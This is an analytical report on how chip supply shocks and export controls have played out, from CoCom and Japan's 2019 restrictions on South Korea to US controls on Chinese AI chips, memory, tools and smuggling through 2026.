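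On 4 July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in western Japan that made about 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the plastic cases around chips. According to Tech Monitor, most companies had stocks for one or two months, Sumitomo had trouble finding another source, and a restart looked at least six months away. Memory prices rose in anticipation of a shortage. But the plant was producing again by December, and the industry's trade association said there would be no shortage (Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*).

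If buyers hold enough stock for s months of normal use and lose a fraction f of their supply, the stock lasts s / f months. With 60% of supply gone, one or two months of resin would last between 1.7 and 3.3 months. The plant was shut for about five months, so buyers presumably covered the difference by turning to other producers or using resin more sparingly.

An earthquake in Taiwan on 21 September 1999 cut power to the Hsinchu science park, which had 28 fabs. Taiwan's foundries dominated contract chipmaking, which was then a much smaller part of the industry than it is now. TSMC's buildings survived, and standby power let it shut down its machines in an orderly way (TSMC (1999)). Semiconductor Digest reported that full power returned on the fifth day and that TSMC's output was back to 90% by the eighth. Spot prices of some common chips initially rose from $14.50 to as much as $17, and some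 analysts doubted that the increase would last (Los Angeles Times (1999)). Customers waited, since they could not have moved a chip design to another foundry in a week, and a week's lost output is only about 2% of a year's.

The March 2011 earthquake in north-eastern Japan stopped two plants that made 25% of the world's silicon wafers (Cuya, *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material*, 2011). One analyst expected the larger plant, Shin-Etsu's, to need until October to recover fully (Los Angeles Times, *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw*, 2011). Another analyst later said that wafer output had returned to full capacity by July and that large inventories had covered most of the gap (The Register, *Tech titans say sayonara to Japan in quake wake*, 2012). This fits the calculation that one month of stock can cover the loss of a quarter of supply for four months. Wafers sell mostly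 on contract, so no spot price shows this shock as clearly as memory prices showed the earlier ones.

Many buyers also had other suppliers. Evertiq reported that Powerchip, a Taiwanese memory maker, bought wafers from four companies and could replace Shin-Etsu's share from the other three. It also reported that two other DRAM makers with about a month of stock began negotiating with new vendors.

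Buyers of more specialised products had fewer options. The same earthquake stopped production at Renesas, which had 42% of the world market for the processors that control cars, according to *Japan quake and its impact on Japanese robotic industry*. A carmaker tests a specific chip for each model, so it can't quickly switch to another company's, even if that company has spare capacity.

Repairs soon reversed three of the four losses, but not the one caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lasers in deep-ultraviolet scanners use neon, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made 45% to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade supply. Both stopped work within weeks of the invasion (TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022)). Prices had already risen several-fold, according to Tom's Hardware, and Russia restricted exports of noble gases, including neon,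 that summer. Even so, no major chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon.

Buyers had some warning, because neon's spot price had risen 600% in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Some chipmakers then found other sources, and Ukraine lost about 20% of the world market. But the United States still depended heavily on Ukrainian neon in 2022, according to the US International Trade Commission. Few sites produce enough neon to be worth purifying, and the American market for these laser gases was only about $40 million a year, so new suppliers had little to gain.

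In 2022 chipmakers could draw on neon stocks, recycling and extra output from other countries. The Royal Society of Chemistry notes that neon is a by-product of steelmaking, and that a South Korean steel company had opened a new facility in January, just before Russia invaded Ukraine. China was the other main source, and the South China Morning Post reported that China's share of world supply might rise to 50%. For buyers outside China, that would replace one concentrated source with another.

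### Months or a decade

In all four cases buyers managed within months, although in three of them the supplier had provided a quarter or more of some important product. But in 1993, 1999 and 2011 buyers mostly waited while the original supplier repaired its plant. Those cases provide good evidence about stocks but very little about how quickly another company could have learned to make the product. Only the neon case tests that, and even then other companies already knew how to make neon.

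Challengers in lithography, DRAM and logic needed much longer. Nikon took five to ten years to overtake GCA, depending on the account of the stepper market, and ASML took 18 years from its founding to reach first place. TSMC, founded in 1987, needed about three decades to pass Intel. These challengers had to improve a complicated product through many generations while customers were using the leader's version, and a stockpile or spare factory would not have shortened that process much.

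A fab uses up its neon and wafers within months, but its existing scanners can run for many years if it can get parts and servicing. So if ASML's factory burned down, existing fabs would keep producing, but expansion and the move to newer nodes would slow.

None of the four shocks involved the sole supplier of a complex machine, and none was a deliberate cut-off, which a government can aim at one country and maintain for years. The history includes only four shocks and six lost leads, some of them connected, so it gives a rough idea of timescales but not a precise estimate for any particular step.

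## What did earlier export controls on chip technology achieve?

Governments have also withheld chip technology on purpose. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and Japan restricted sales of three chip materials to South Korea in 2019.

### Why controlling a hub gives a state power

The usual starting point is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which describes the world economy as networks of nodes such as banks, internet exchanges and factories. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, so a few nodes grow into hubs. Companies build hubs because they're efficient, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries. It can collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and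 Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and about 11,000 in 2016. A bank that loses access can't just switch to a rival, because the other banks would have to switch too. But the United States can't easily shut a country out of SWIFT without European agreement. Most of the big internet companies were American, and the law let the US government collect data from them, but it had no legal means of making them cut other countries off.

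In theory, chokepoint leverage over chips depends on about five conditions. A production step is a chokepoint if it has few suppliers and no quick substitute. Farrell and Newman point out that oil, by contrast, has too many sellers for any one government to control. If the suppliers are in several countries, their governments have to agree on what to withhold. Officials also have to stop smuggling and resale, and the target has to need the item badly.

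Smuggling is a bigger problem for controls on chip technology than for controls on bank messaging, because SWIFT can end a bank's service by disconnecting it, while a smuggled machine keeps working for years. Farrell and Newman expect chokepoint power to weaken because countries leave a network when the harms of staying outweigh the benefits. They don't estimate how long this takes.

### How CoCom worked

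In 1949 the United States passed an Export Control Act and set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) with its allies. Membership eventually reached seventeen countries, including most of NATO and Japan. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods with military uses, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, and each government then licensed or refused its own companies' exports. A member could ask for an exception if an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach the armed forces. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year.

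CoCom didn't stop the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival for four decades, as Lind and Mastanduno (2025) note in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. It may have achieved the more modest aim of keeping Western technology ahead, but the evidence for that is largely expert estimates. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, that lead means chips with two to six times as many components. But Mountain's figure is for the whole lead, only part of which came from the controls.

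Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The Defense Department later calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

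A lead of ten years or more in the mid-1970s is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate from 1978. The two may have measured different things, such as the best laboratory chips and volume production. The people who made the estimates also had a stake in them. Mountain was judging a programme he had run, and the Defense Department was arguing for strict controls in the 1980s. The figures support a lead of several years, but they are poor evidence of how much CoCom added to it.

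### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools, not chips. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that CoCom had banned. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that the suppliers also updated the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984. Norway's trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's had registered them as older models that CoCom didn't control. The equipment went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used it to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987.

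Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, also in breach of the rules. Several allied countries could make these machines, so once one of them sold, the others lost business by refusing and did little to keep the technology from the Soviet Union.

Washington sanctioned the suppliers. Galeev and Sastry describe this case as the only evasion that drew a strong American response, and they attribute the severity of that response partly to American worries about Japanese competition. Other serious cases, including the smuggling of semiconductor equipment in the late 1970s, did not draw one.

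### Growing lists, leaks and quarrels

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, technology leaks, and allies quarrel.

CoCom's members wanted a short list that would leave ordinary trade alone, but American officials kept finding reasons to add to it. The Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department in 1976, argued for controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, because know-how lets a country make its own. But civilian and military products often depend on the same know-how. The report even favoured controls on ordinary computers, on the theory that using them would prepare Soviet society for more advanced technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export restrictions to punish the Soviet Union for conduct such as the trial of a dissident and the invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted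 on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Each addition increased the number of licences officials had to check and put more of allied companies' sales at risk.

The Soviet Union meanwhile worked hard to get round the lists. The KGB had set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were stealing technology around the world, some by bribing customs officials or setting up dummy companies. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. People usually cite this figure to show how badly CoCom leaked, but it also implies that ordinary trade supplied no more than a quarter, so the controls had probably blocked much of what the Soviets could otherwise have bought more cheaply.

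The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign companies too. Western European governments, which were backing a pipeline project with the Soviets, told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, even though trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade.

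### Did CoCom or the Soviet economy hold the Soviets back?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that problems within the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom's export controls did. Adopting a new process could make factory managers miss their quotas. Soviet planners chose to copy Western chips and equipment, but by the time engineers had reproduced a plant, Western companies had newer technology. Hanson found similar problems in the Soviet chemical industry, where importing Western equipment made the country more dependent on imports.

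A simple formula separates the two explanations. When a Soviet copy reaches volume production, its lag behind the Western original is

L = a + c

where a is the time it takes to obtain the original and c is the time it takes to copy it and produce it in quantity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is two years and c is six. Removing every control might cut a to almost nothing, but the lag would only fall from eight years to six.

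But controls could also have lengthened c. A smuggled machine usually comes without spare parts, training or a service contract. Galeev and Sastry, drawing on Soviet archives, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee bidding against one another for the same IBM computer. One can blame that waste on central planning or on the controls that made IBM computers scarce.

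Galeev and Sastry take the more favourable view of CoCom. They write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", and note that it was in place before transistors transformed telecommunications, which reinforced America's early lead. The Soviet Union never produced a computer maker that could compete abroad. But later in the essay they call the results arguably mixed, so their view is closer to Lind and Mastanduno's than that phrase suggests. Both pairs accept that CoCom leaked and that the Soviets made poor use of what they got, and they disagree mainly about how much the controls added.

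Better dates would help settle this. For each important chip or machine, historians would need to know when Western companies first sold it, when the Soviets obtained one, and when Soviet factories could produce it in volume. Long delays before the Soviets obtained an item would support the view that CoCom's controls held them back. Long delays between obtaining it and producing it in volume would support the economic explanation, particularly where the Soviets had proper service and parts.

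A second test is to compare industries. Soviet chemical plants could import Western equipment and still failed to become self-sufficient, which counts against CoCom as the main cause of the chip lag, though this is only one industry. A third test is whether the gap changed when enforcement did. According to the Defense Department's figures, it shrank over a decade that began with lax enforcement, as one would expect if controls mattered, but extensive Soviet espionage in those years could also explain the change. CoCom probably added a few years at most to a lag that the Soviet system would have produced anyway.

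### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced restrictions on exporting three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used mainly in displays. Sales were still allowed, but exporters who had held bulk licences now had to apply for a licence for each shipment, and people in the industry feared this could take three months or more, according to Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*. Japan said it acted because South Korea had failed to prevent the resale of sensitive goods, but many analysts traced the decision to a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japan had used as forced labour up to 1945.

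Japan supplied a much smaller share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride and polyimide imports than its reported share of world supply would suggest. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Limit Damage from the Japan–South Korea Trade Dispute* put Japan's share of world supply at 94% for fluorinated polyimide, 92% for photoresist and 70% for hydrogen fluoride. Customs data show that in 2018 Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports but only 32% of its hydrogen fluoride and 21% of its polyimide, according to Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*.

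The customs categories mix crude material with the very pure grades that chipmakers need. Japan produces less than 5% of the world's hydrogen fluoride, far less than China, but Japanese companies buy crude Chinese material and purify it. A chipmaker has to spend time and money testing any replacement. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, quoted a market analyst who thought the dispute might cost South Korea as much as 2.6% of its GDP in 2020.

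Makioka and Zhang found that the value of Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 87.9% relative to its exports to other countries and of other products. Their estimates for each period imply that the value was about 92% below its 2017 level in the second half of 2019, 83% below in 2020 and 85% below in early 2021. The weight shipped fell even further, but it had already been dropping before July 2019, so the value is a safer guide.

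Exports of the other two materials, photoresist and polyimide, didn't fall. South Korean buyers stocked up on photoresist in July 2019, bought slightly less for a few months and then returned to normal. Japan had restricted only photoresist for EUV, and in December it began allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. The polyimide restrictions also covered only part of the customs category. The data might therefore not show some disruption to the grades that Japan controlled, but South Korea's chip production doesn't seem to have suffered much. Makioka and Zhang found that Korean firms' domestic production rose after the restrictions.

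South Korean companies found other sources fairly quickly. Photoresist imports from Belgium began rising almost at once, and companies also bought more materials from the United States and Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix asked Foosung, possibly the only Korean maker of hydrogen fluoride, to produce more, and LG Display tested supplies from Taiwan and China. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that firms mostly adjusted their supply chains and did not increase research spending in the short term. Firms that could already make the materials added capacity. Much as with neon in 2022, it helped a great deal that other companies already knew how to make the product.

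Some of the new supply may have been Japanese. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6% after the restrictions, and Makioka and Zhang raise the possibility that some of it went on to South Korea. Japanese companies also increased production at their South Korean affiliates, and Goodman and colleagues note that at least one Taiwanese producer appears to have Japanese ties. South Korea became less exposed to Japanese export licences, but trade figures by country probably overstate how much its reliance on Japanese companies fell.

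The restrictions also hurt Japan. Shares in two hydrogen fluoride makers, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell by 20% and 16% within about six weeks, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains*, though other events may have contributed. Japan's total production of these materials held up, probably because its companies sold more elsewhere.

Japan gained little politically from the restrictions. South Korea took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in September 2019. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, shortly after a new South Korean government had proposed compensating victims of forced labour through a Korean foundation. Japan could count the proposal as a success, but it came almost four years later and after a change of president, so the restrictions may have had little to do with it. The episode fits Drezner's remark, quoted by Lind and Mastanduno,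 that a position of this kind "merely increases the probability of coercion being attempted".

### How quickly the leverage faded

Japan could use its leverage over hydrogen fluoride only once. Its government approved some sales as early as August 2019, but two years later exports were still about 85% below their level before the restrictions, so a second cut-off would have withheld only about a seventh as much trade as the first. Licensing may have held sales down, since the restrictions were still formally in place, but buyers also had little reason to return. Goodman and colleagues had reported that importers were very uncomfortable depending on licences that might change with the political mood.

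They also predicted that Korean chipmakers would have an incentive to buy less from Japan throughout the supply chain. But Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable change in Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment to South Korea by 2021, perhaps because the machines are much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride.

Export controls may also drive away customers they don't target. Lind and Mastanduno report that American controls on satellite parts, which also applied to foreign products containing them, encouraged foreign companies to design products without those parts. American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. Other things also changed in that market, so the controls may explain only part of the fall.

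CoCom's leverage lasted longer. The controls worked reasonably well in the 1960s and loosened in the 1970s, yet the Defense Department estimated that the United States was still four to six years ahead of the Soviet Union in microelectronics in the mid-1980s. This was partly because chips kept improving. A smuggled chip or machine was soon out of date, so the Soviets had to keep obtaining new ones. With the milling machines, one successful sale was enough to end most of the West's leverage, because a shipyard that had learned to make quiet propellers could go on making them.

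Lind and Mastanduno conclude that chokepoint controls work best in the short term, before the target adapts. That conclusion does not fit well with a Western lead that lasted through almost four decades of CoCom, unless weaknesses in the Soviet economy explain most of the lead. If they do, a more capable target might have caught up much sooner under the same controls.

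## What have the controls on China achieved since 2018?

China is a far more capable target than the Soviet Union was. It assembles much of the world's electronics and has large chip designers and manufacturers, and until 2018 its companies could buy nearly any chip and most chipmaking machines on the open market. The United States has since withheld more and more of these chips and machines, and the Netherlands and Japan have also withheld some machines. By the end of 2026 the controls had clearly limited the number and performance of the AI chips China could make. They had done much less to hold back Chinese AI models, and China had used its own control over certain minerals to win concessions.

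### Eight years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. In April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its management.

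In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, China's largest telecoms and phone company, on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. Huawei could manage without many American chips because it designed its own phone chips and had TSMC make them. In 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

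From October 2022 BIS restricted whole categories of goods as well as individual companies.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, withholds ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC, China's largest foundry, on the Entity List |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts powerful AI chips, tools for advanced fabs, and Americans' work at those fabs |
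| July–September 2023 | Japan restricts 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands restricts ASML's better immersion scanners |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits to catch products that Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more tools, and lists about 140 more companies |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, which would cap AI chip exports to most countries |
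| April–July 2025 | BIS requires licences for Nvidia's H20, then agrees to grant them |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds the diffusion rule |

BIS scores AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The October 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the H800, with slower connections and almost the same computing speed. BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia then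 designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400. It could read its memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running trained models.

### How American rules reach goods made abroad

Most of the goods in the table come from factories outside the United States, and BIS reaches them mainly through the foreign direct product rule. The rule treats an item made abroad as American for licensing purposes if certain American technology or software went into it, or if the plant that made it relies on American equipment. Almost every advanced fab uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so in practice BIS can cover any advanced chip. A separate rule covers foreign goods with more than a minimum share of American content, usually 25%. A foreign company that breaks these rules risks losing its American suppliers.

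The United States has mostly preferred to restrict chipmaking machines through agreements with allies, since the Dutch and Japanese governments dislike having American law applied to their companies. The December 2024 rules exempted countries with similar controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan. As with CoCom, getting allies to cooperate meant accepting a looser control list, so Chinese fabs could go on buying some immersion scanners that American officials would have liked to block.

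The rule of November 2026 goes further than any of these, because it covers the use of chips as well as their sale. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent computing power abroad on chips that they could not import. Under the new rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the combined performance of roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also requires licences for certain chips bound for Indonesia,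 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The licence requirement for remote access took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving the customers it covers had 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In December 2026 it was too early to measure any effect. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority to impose the requirement, because BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access and Congress had not passed one.

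### The H20 and the H200

China bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). After the United States eased the restriction in July, China restricted the imports itself. Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China for the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but the American restriction had been in force for most of that quarter.

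In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

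Despite US approvals, only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by July 2026, according to Kessler (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) reported that Beijing was approving imports case by case and that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason.

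Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of this family of chips to China for the quarter to 25 October, or about 120,000 chips at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the waiting chips as sold, or the count is too high. If the count is right, the chips could together do about two-thirds as many operations per second as all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Beijing was apparently willing to go without a good deal of compute to protect demand for Chinese chips.

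### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei leads the Chinese companies that design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's 2026 chips would average about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. Together they would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's would equal about 23 million. Huawei's total would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the optimistic end of Epoch's range.

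About a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 still depend on foreign memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI based these estimates on reports about memory supply, so the split between chips is less certain than the total. The total matches Huawei's expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

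SMIC is China's only foundry with a 7 nm-class process, and it has had to develop that process without EUV. Its best version, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 showed real progress in density but a large remaining gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Fifteen Chinese designers are competing for SMIC's limited capacity at this node (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*), so good new designs may not lead to many more chips.

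Nobody outside the companies knows SMIC's yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier, but those figures may not reflect SMIC's yields, because many processor dies in that year's leading Ascend turned out to come from TSMC. Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI illustrates how die size affects yield by assuming that SMIC gets 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. Under the yield formula given earlier, that implies a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre, and yields of about 18% for the older Ascend die and 35% for the newer one. The 70% is only an assumption, but Huawei would have had little reason to shrink the die if SMIC's yields were close to TSMC's.

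China's share of the world's AI compute also includes imported chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)), about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

### Memory

The December 2024 controls on HBM may have limited Chinese AI chips more than any other rule, though the effect came late. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the controls began, and have been using them up since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

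China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to make HBM. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

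In this forecast, Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 times in 2028 (11 × 9). The first factor, the gap in memory, shrinks a great deal as Chinese memory makers catch up, but the second grows because Nvidia's processors improve much faster than Huawei's. By 2028, the controls on lithography would matter more than the controls on memory.

Smuggling makes little difference. Even if Huawei somehow obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. But forecasts to 2028 depend on plans that companies often change. In September 2026, Huawei brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

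### Chipmaking tools

China's spending on chipmaking tools rose despite the controls. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, put Chinese purchases at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. Much of the money went to equipment for older nodes, which the rules mostly did not restrict, and some went to stockpiling by fabs that expected tighter rules. The machines bought in 2023 and 2024 will keep making chips for China long after sales stop, so a cut-off would mainly limit how far SMIC can expand.

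Chinese buyers have since turned to tools the controls don't cover. Huawei plans to stack processor layers, partly to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, and most machines for bonding the layers are uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

China's own scanners remain well behind. In November 2026 SMEE, the firm that Khan described in 2021 as planning an immersion tool, showed a model of a new dry lithography machine, an older technology than immersion (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026)). Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more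 realistic. Khan's estimate of at least a decade would put commercial scanners at 2031 or later, which is close to the 2030 estimate. Lithography is the clearest success for the controls, because in seven years China has been unable to buy an EUV scanner or build one that can make chips.

### Smuggled chips

AI chips are much easier to smuggle than scanners. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. China legally bought H20s equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s.

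CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch used part of the CNAS method.

Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In September 2026 Epoch called this $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap covers only one country, and it isn't proof, because customs offices often disagree about the origin and value of goods for innocent reasons. If the $3.2 billion of servers held the same mix of chips as the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American indictment, they would amount to roughly 180,000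 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's total.

### AI models

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one anyone can download) on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

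The models can be closer because Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's parent company had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's then most advanced chips by mid-2022, before the controls on those chips (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). Others used H20s, smuggled chips or data centres rented abroad. Having less compute also pushed engineers to use it more efficiently, and they could learn from published research and from the outputs of American models.

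Attempts to train on Huawei's chips have gone less well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training of V4, which it released in preview in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that "training" can mean anything from the expensive first stage to light adjustments at the end, and that Huawei did not specify which stage ran on its chips. A compute shortage may also limit how many people a company can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis) found that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware.

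### Why cause is hard to establish

China would have tried to build its own chip industry even without the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced self-sufficiency targets in 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. Some of the money China has spent since the ban would have gone into fabs and tools anyway.

Stockpiling also hides each rule's effect for a year or two, and can even temporarily reverse it. Judged by Huawei's output in 2025, the HBM controls would have seemed to do nothing. Low sales of American chips are also hard to attribute to American controls alone. Chinese companies bought few of Nvidia's H200s in 2026, but American officials were approving sales while Chinese officials were holding them up. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast from the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's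 AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, and attributes the drop to both governments.

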